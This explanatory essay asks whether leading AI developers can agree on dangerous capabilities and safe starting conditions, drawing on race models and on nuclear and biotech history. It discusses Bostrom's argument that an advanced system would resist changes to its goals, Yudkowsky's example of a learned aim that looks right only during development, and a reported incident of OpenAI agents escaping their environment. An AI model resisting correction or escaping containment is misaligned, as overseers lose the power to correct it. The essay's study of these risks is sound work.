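# Can the leading AI developers agree on what is dangerous and on safe starting conditions?

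## What would have to be agreed, and by whom

A shared technical understanding among AI developers would be an agreement on which abilities of an AI model are dangerous, how to tell whether a model has them, and what evidence would change their minds. A related idea is safe initial conditions, the state that a system and its surroundings (its trained aims, monitoring, security and human oversight) must be in before its developers build something more capable. Both matter outside the industry because several companies are racing to build AI that surpasses people, and a serious accident or misuse at one of them would affect more people than its customers.

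### The developers

Frontier developers are the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI did not sign, but they placed above Google in the September ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm took the top four places, in that order. Chinese developers often publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the House Committee on Homeland Security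 (2026) found that American businesses already use these widely, in ways that are hard to track. Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind vary. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published in November, said it could reach nine.

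### How a model is built

Engineers first pretrain a model. They take a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and have it predict each next word (strictly, each next word fragment) in an enormous quantity of text and code from the ones before. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its error on that word is −ln p. The pretraining loss is the average of these errors, and an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower it. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 2.3 means a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words at every step. The model picks up facts about viruses or computer networks because they help it predict text. Nobody enters these facts by hand, and its makers find out what it has learned by testing what it can do.

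In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A person or another program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use this stage to shape the model's aims, but only indirectly, by choosing what to reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the result must deviate from the intended objective, however well someone has specified it, because the network may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour exactly, it trains on a finite sample of situations, and training stops short of the best parameters it could have found. This argument doesn't establish how large the deviation is, though, and a small one may be harmless.

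### Hazards and the policies that address them

A hazardous capability is something a model can do that could cause mass harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or doing AI research unsupervised. AI research is included because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) uses the term only for the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor autonomously, which some people expect as early as the summer of 2027. Under the wider definition, recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree and has already begun. Two companies could therefore promise to hold off from recursive self-improvement and mean different things by it.

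A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023.

### Four meanings of agreement

Someone who asks whether the developers "agree" about danger could be asking about any of four things:

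- facts: this capability is dangerous;
- a measure: this test shows whether a model has it;
- conditions: these safeguards must be in place first;
- action: we will all wait until they are.

Developers could all agree that a model is dangerous if it could help a novice with no laboratory training make a pathogen, and still disagree about how to recognise such a model. Suppose one company gives its model a written exam on laboratory problems and finds that it outscores professional virologists. Another recruits a hundred novices, lets half of them use the model, and counts how many in each half complete a harmless stand-in for the real procedure. If 6 of 50 succeed with the model and 4 of 50 without it (the numbers are invented), the difference is four percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of that size. The first company would then consider the model dangerous, and the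 second would not.

Suppose the developers settle on the trial with novices, and a later model clearly does help the novices. They can still disagree about safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own computers may think it is enough to screen users' questions and refuse the dangerous ones. A company that publishes its weights cannot rely on screening, because anyone who downloads the model can remove it. That company would have to keep the dangerous material out of the training data, or not publish the weights. Others may reply that even the first company's screening is worth little until it can also stop thieves from copying the weights.

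Developers that agree on a list of safeguards must still agree on who waits for whom. If one developer is ready in March and its rivals need until June, waiting costs it three months of sales, and it has to trust that the rivals are not training something better in the meantime. Agreement on facts does not by itself lead to action. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described AI leaders who accept the danger and want governments, rivals or outside bodies to impose the restraint. The four agreements also do not have to come in order. The companies in the White House accord agreed on action before they agreed on what to measure. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January dates for the control standards.

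What each developer knows about the others also matters. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a picnic. Two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own, so everyone at the table already knows that somebody is messy. The cook then says so aloud and starts ringing a bell, promising dessert once the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other were the only messy one, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own immediately, so her own face must be messy too. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. They could work this out because the announcement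 made common knowledge of a fact each of them already knew.

AI companies can be in the diners' position. Each may have private results showing that its model helps novices, and may suspect the same of its rivals' models, without knowing what the rivals know or how they would respond. Publishing results on an agreed test would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not remove the temptation to break a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Both know they would do better if they helped each other harvest. But whoever gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps, and corn rots in both fields.

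### Where "safe initial conditions" comes from

To agree on starting conditions, developers need some theory of how AI systems behave as they become more capable, and the best-known theory predates today's models. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He held that "the setting up of initial conditions" was of the utmost importance, above all the choice of the system's top-level goal.

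In a draft chapter that borrowed from engineering, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that civil engineers have two weapons, "choice of initial conditions, and safety margin." An engineer cannot tell whether an arbitrary structure will carry a thirty-ton vehicle, but she doesn't need to. She picks one design that she can tell will carry it, and makes it stronger than necessary. The finished chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

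Why should the starting point matter so much? Bostrom's answer begins with the system's own choices. Suppose it has a top goal X and could rewrite itself to pursue Y instead. It judges that option, like any other, by the goal it has now, so it compares how much X it can expect either way:

E[X | keep X] > E[X | switch to Y]

The inequality will generally hold, since a system that works for Y has no reason to bring about X. The system therefore keeps its goal, whether that is making paperclips or human welfare. People might try to change the goal, but a system far more able than they are could block them. Bostrom (2012) later defended the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, greater intelligence will not correct a system's bad aims, and its makers have to find their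 mistakes while they can still change it.

Bostrom himself noted that the argument that a system will try to keep its goals applies only to one with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have. Today's models may not have one either, because training produces a mass of parameters, none of which is a written statement of a goal. Resistance would still be a concern, because a system whose aims nobody can alter can't be corrected, even if those aims are muddled.

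Yudkowsky's chapter adds a reason why testing may miss the mistake. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and treat it as their reward. Yudkowsky argued that while such a machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. With far greater powers, it might satisfy the same learned recogniser by making countless tiny pictures of smiles. Its aim would be the same throughout, but would look right only during development. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network, when reinforcement learning is simply a framework that separates a system's motives from its means. That seems fair about the framework, but it does not settle how a learned motive will carry over to situations outside the training.

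### Correcting systems along the way

The main objection is that nobody has to get everything right at the start. Developers build in many small steps, each model somewhat more able than the last, and can fix one model's faults before training the next. Hibbard's design partly reflected this, since people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting how the machine recognized happiness. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, compares training to raising a child and rejects the comparison with computer security, because a model in training does not face adversaries to the same extent. He also rejects the comparison with a rocket, because engineers can often swap a model's components without much changing what it does. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that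 hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. This gives the objection some support, because people noticed a serious failure and could still stop.

Yudkowsky replies that small steps in input need not produce small steps in output. He compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers. For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. A single improvement then yields 1 + k + k² + … in total, which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below one. At k = 0.9994 the total is about 1,667 and the process dies out. At k = 1.0006 the total grows without limit. Fermi's team crossed that gap by adding layers at a steady pace and then gradually withdrawing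 a control rod. At 1.0006 the reaction doubled every two minutes, but it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons did not emerge about ten seconds late.

I'd call the reactor at least as good an example for the other side.

 

Fermi had calculated beforehand that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers. He had instruments that tracked the reaction, and an emergency rod had already shut the pile down once that morning. Small steps were safe because he knew how close the pile was to going critical. AI developers have no comparable theory to predict how many further improvements one improvement will bring. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether they can measure how close they are to such a threshold, and whether the faults that matter will show up while people can still fix them.

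Yudkowsky admitted that he had no calculation for a sudden jump. He argued for preparing for one as a precaution, because safeguards built for a sudden jump should also work for gradual progress, but not the reverse, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. He also refused to count on monitoring, or on the power to rewrite a system against its will, since a smarter system could defeat both. The only protection he considered indispensable was a system that does not want to do harm. Current proposals for safe conditions also include monitoring, security and human oversight, which make most sense for people who expect to correct systems as they go. Two developers could sign the same list of conditions but disagree about which ones are essential.

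### How many developers have to agree

Yudkowsky's chapter also sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A plan that needs everyone fails if anyone defects, and he thought such plans unworkable. A plan that needs a majority can succeed only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. A local plan needs one group with enough talent and money to finish a particular task. He argued that people can't choose which of these situations they are in, because the technology determines how much damage one AI can do.

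The pathogen example comes close to requiring agreement from every developer. A single open-weight model that helped novices would be enough to create the danger, whatever other developers had promised, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. If only the six signatories of the White House accord held back, they might gain roughly the time Chinese developers need to catch up, some four to nine months on the estimates above. That time could be worth having if governments used it to prepare. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in September that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported.

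## Why an agreement might be worth having: the race as a model

Developers who keep an agreement give up some speed, so they need a reason to think they would do worse without one. The usual reason is that in a race, each company, acting sensibly on its own, takes more risk than the companies would choose together. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races. The models are too crude to predict what a real company will do, but they are good for checking which kinds of shared knowledge would reduce the danger and which might add to it.

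### Teams that can trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk then depends only on the winner's level of precaution. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

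A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to μ, so μ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if μ is 1 and not much if μ is 10.

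Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The easiest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

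s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if that comes to more than 1

When two teams compete with e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The simplest case for an agreement is that if both teams could bind themselves to s = 1, each would win as often as before, and each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

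When each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up matters. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its precautions to s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, and it would then expect a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader picks s = Δ/e. Two bitter rivals who know they are almost equally capable therefore take almost no precautions.

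The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Greater enmity always raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, and adding teams nearly always does the same. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first in a larger field. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

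*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) later also found that the number of competitors matters, but through a different mechanism. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative.

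### Knowing your rivals and knowing the danger

Risk rises down the table. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard because the teams would be better off not knowing. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, a close race between the top two teams is enough for a disaster, and that is much more common. The order of the last two rows can reverse if enmity is low and skill counts for less. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private.

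Should developers then keep their test results to themselves? Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the answer depends on a simplification in the original model, where the higher score always wins. They replaced that rule with a weighted lottery between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

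exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is the race's "decisiveness". At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the original rule returns. With μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. At that value a state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins roughly 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins 95%. In less decisive races, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm done when two states learn that they are close.

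Developers sell competing models side by side, and nobody can identify a finish line, which suggests that small leads in the AI race don't decide much. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to give the first company a lead its rivals can't close would set m, the decisiveness of the race, much higher. So two developers could disagree about whether openness is safe because they disagree about how AI will progress.

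Emery-Xu and colleagues also use historical cases. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information would probably have calmed that race. Information had the opposite effect when the launch of Sputnik showed Americans that a close rival had got ahead, and they put a satellite into orbit four months later. Both cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

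*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that laggards give up. Players who fell behind in its race game chose unsafe development more often. Two players who always developed safely could expect 59 points each, and two who never did could expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the highest risk they could build up, so racing left both worse off once p passed about 13%. However, each player's risk in the game affected only that player, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone.

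These findings are all about knowledge of rivals' positions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team already knows how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, and knows that the others know. Their result is a reason not to publish a ranking of developers, but it isn't a reason for developers to keep quiet when they discover that some capability helps novices make pathogens. In practice, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability also reveals how capable the model is. An agreement could limit what rivals learn by having an outsider report only whether a model has passed a threshold.

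### Two developers and a prize of 100

What happens when developers disagree about the danger itself? A small game with made-up payoffs is enough to see it. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are cautious, each can expect half of the prize, and there is still a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so each expects 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If either of them races, the chance of disaster is p for both. Should no disaster happen, a lone racer can expect 90 and its cautious rival 10, while two racers can expect 50 each. One developer's expected payoffs are then:

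| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be cautious | 47.5 | 10(1 − p) |
| Race | 90(1 − p) | 50(1 − p) |

Say both believe that p is 0.2. Against a cautious rival, racing brings 72 and caution 47.5. Against a racing rival, racing brings 40 and caution 8. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 40, when they could have had 47.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. (If p were below 0.05, two racers would do better than two cautious developers, and they would have no dilemma to solve.)

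Racing against a cautious rival becomes worse than matching its caution when 90(1 − p) falls below 47.5, which happens once p exceeds about 0.47. If both developers believe that p is 0.6, a lone racer can expect only 36, so neither wants to break a truce. But mutual racing is also stable, because two racers expect 20 each and one that stopped alone would expect 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. The developers no longer have a reason to cheat a partner they trust, but they still need to be sure of each other.

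If one developer puts the chance of disaster at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, both race. The first races whatever the other does. The second would keep a truce if the first did, but it can see that the first won't, and it expects a payoff of 20 from racing and 4 from holding back alone. It therefore races even though it thinks disaster is more likely than not. Persuading the first developer that the higher estimate is right would change this. A compromise on 0.4 would not, because both would still face a prisoner's dilemma. At least as long as the companies count only their own gains and losses, an agreement about danger leads to restraint only if the evidence shows that the danger is large.

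The threshold is so high because a disaster in the game means only losing the prize. If a disaster counts as −100, racing against a cautious rival is no longer worthwhile at p = 0.25. In the model in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nothing changes if nobody builds a superintelligence. The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. A developer who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should want a mutual pause at a 10% risk. If the disaster would be 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. A commenter pointed out that leaders may see the stakes differently, because for an individual, fast progress could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely.

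The argument has also spread to writing about states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, with recasting the contest between countries as a trust dilemma. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish player. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she grants that the companies are visibly racing, but says people can play hard at a game while being wrong about which game it is.

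Still, even the risk of a very large disaster doesn't stop a race by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest to move first, in which the catastrophe doesn't affect how the players compare their options because it would hit them all equally. The same thing happens in the column of the small game where the rival is already racing. The factor (1 − p) applies to both options there, so no amount of danger makes it worth stopping alone.

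How sure must a developer be of its rival? If q is the probability that the rival is cautious and p is 0.6, caution is the better choice when

47.5q + 4(1 − q) > 36q + 20(1 − q)

or when q is above 58%. At p = 0.8 it need only be above 21%, so the graver the shared belief, the less trust the developers need. But q depends on what the rival believes, and on what the rival thinks this developer believes. Two companies that both privately put p at 0.6 will race if each suspects the other of putting it at 0.2. They need common knowledge of the danger, as the diners in the previous section needed the cook to speak. There is some evidence that this matters outside theory. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed experiments on such dilemmas in 1980 and concluded that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to think others won't defect, as Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy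 of Productivity*, recounts.

### When developers can watch and respond

Real developers can change speed at any time and react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that set their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays level with safety knowledge or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk can grow with the gap. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

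The outcome turns on the effective hazard, a single number that sums up how dangerous it is to race away from the safety line:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint pace in line with safety;
- between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and a plan to race whatever the rival does is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work an example at 0.9, where both firms would prefer to pace. A leader that slows down for a rival determined to race, and resumes when the rival catches up, gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Even this 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race.

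In the small game, one racer is enough to bring on the full risk, so the top range has no counterpart there. In that range, a leader that pauses lowers the danger, because the risk depends on the most capable firm. Which description is more accurate depends on the hazard. A leader can withhold the world's most capable model on its own, but it can't stop a rival from releasing an open-weight model that is already capable enough to be dangerous.

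Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress for a period L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. In the middle range, provided the hazard has a low enough ceiling, pacing survives only if L is short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste, even when they know each other's capabilities. Openness is more useful to firms that can respond, because it lets them detect a breach and answer it. Both models assume that everybody agrees on the danger, and the small game suggests that much depends on this assumption.

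### Five things that help, and the case for starting early

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, compare the same four outcomes and draw out five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each matches a quantity in the small game:

- high trust: a developer thinks its rival is likely to cooperate (q);
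- shared upside: mutual caution is worth a lot (47.5);
- low exposure: being the only cautious one doesn't cost much (10(1 − p));
- low advantage: being the only racer doesn't gain much (90(1 − p));
- shared downside: mutual racing is bad for both (50(1 − p)).

A shared understanding of danger mainly affects the last two and, through them, trust. Developers can also change the payoffs directly. Suppose the loser of a race got 30 instead of 10, leaving a lone racer with 70. Racing against a cautious rival would then stop being worthwhile at p = 0.32, and at p = 0.6 a developer would need only 29% confidence in its rival. In 2018 OpenAI made roughly this type of promise, saying it would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The promise depended on people being able to agree on which projects fit that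 description.

Askell and colleagues recommend that developers correct false beliefs about the risks and about how far their interests conflict, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who keep to safety standards. They admit that their analysis is too simple. Companies can cooperate to varying degrees or cut safety without realising it, and a vague agreement may have no clear line between keeping it and breaking it.

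Nick Bostrom made a broader case for collaboration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the benefits he expected: more safety, slower progress that leaves time to respond, less damage from conflict, more sharing of safety ideas, and a fairer division of the gains. He thought compromise over the gains might be easier than it looks, because a second fortune is worth less to most people than the first. He also wanted collaboration to begin early, while nobody knows who will win the race and everyone has a reason to accept fair terms. But few people think the matter is important that early, so he suggested that developers start by endorsing a "common good principle", a commitment to build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals.

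Much of that early opportunity has passed, since the companies now know roughly where they stand relative to each other. In any case, one member of the reading group doubted that the principle would last, because everyone would favour it only until somebody had a lead. The principle also doesn't define what counts as dangerous, so a company could sincerely endorse it and carry on as before.

### Does competition also reward safety?

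All of these models assume that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. Miles Brundage, commenting on Bostrom's chapter in the same guide, questioned this. He suggested that a company might invest in safety for selfish reasons if customers reward careful companies, or if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods. He thought the race model too simple to fit reality well, and valued it mostly for exposing assumptions. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) names three ways competition can produce a race to the top: companies have a reason to scrutinise their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products "to the extent that consumers desire this and can tell the difference."

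Drug companies gain a great deal from being first to market, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market forces, which make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected all three to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its makers may misjudge it too. Regulators face the same difficulty, and companies can move abroad to avoid their rules. Liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes, where deterrence matters most, because the damage could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

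Competition should also do more to make AI products reliable for customers than to prevent mass harm to everyone else. Someone who buys a coding assistant doesn't want it to delete her files, and she will notice if it does, but she gains almost nothing from its refusal to help a stranger make a pathogen. An agreed test could narrow this gap by giving large customers, insurers and governments a result to ask for, which would give developers some competitive reason to prevent mass harm.

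The assumption that only the winner's precautions count is also doubtful, and dropping it makes the outlook worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version of the model in which the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Each side then carries the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. When winner and loser count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability, the level of precaution can fall by up to 45%.

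Companies could reduce competition by merging. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. Forethought considered merging Western AGI projects and found it very unclear whether this would help. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might speed up in response, and no competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose abuses. Forethought's best guess was that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. An agreement between separate companies avoids that concentration, but each company can still decide to race.

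## How other technical communities came to agree on a danger

The race models take developers' beliefs about the danger as given, so they don't explain how competitors come to share a belief. The best evidence on that is historical. Physicists, biologists, atmospheric chemists and the companies that run nuclear power plants have all had to decide whether something was dangerous and what to do about it. People remember the successes better than the failures, so the record probably makes agreement look easier than it is.

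### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced the story together from private papers and interviews. In 1933 Szilard realised that if a particle such as a neutron could make a nucleus emit two more, a chain reaction of enormous power might follow. Two years later he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists correctly thought the reactions he had in mind wouldn't work, and they suspected him of wanting to make money because he had patented the idea.

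In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium. Whether this could lead to a chain reaction depended on how many new neutrons each fission released. Leo Szilard told Enrico Fermi, then the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that work on fission should stay secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

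Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that he might later cable about holding back publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and estimated that each fission released about two.

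That month German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle but agreed to follow the majority. Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

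Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone had then imagined, one made from tons of natural uranium. As far as the French knew, the pact was promoted by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they couldn't believe that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report had also led them to think that Americans had already announced the main discovery. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American would have made the plan more plausible to them. In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

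The second attempt to withhold results, in 1940, worked. Szilard had already held back a paper of his own on reactors and talked a few colleagues into doing the same. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found by measurement that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists later made an error in measuring carbon's absorption, which Fermi and Anderson's result could have corrected if it had been published. They gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

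In June two Berkeley physicists published a step toward making plutonium without noticing its relevance to bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Meanwhile, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a procedure that others would accept. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and showed sensitive ones to a small circle. To preserve authors' credit, Breit promised that their papers would eventually be printed with the original dates. Within weeks American physicists had restricted access to their fission research without government help. Two papers on plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 and were published, as promised, but only after the war. APS News (2024) notes that Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan later won a Nobel Prize for the work.

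People changed their minds between the two attempts mostly because of the war. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Weart places Breit's proposal around the beginning of June, as France was collapsing. The American government's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates it to April, before Germany attacked France, but either way the editors were deciding in wartime. The physicists never agreed to slow down. They hid their results from Germany while continuing their own work, which led to the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

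### Recombinant DNA, 1971–82

Biologists had no common enemy and no evidence that anyone had been harmed. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a young microbiologist, phoned Berg to object. He feared that the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg asked other colleagues for their views and postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, some years after Berg's decision.

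By 1973 biologists had a simple way to join DNA from different species. Herbert Boyer described it at a conference that June, and the attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, who met with a few colleagues for a day in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) or to other viral DNA. Many scientists resented the letter, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

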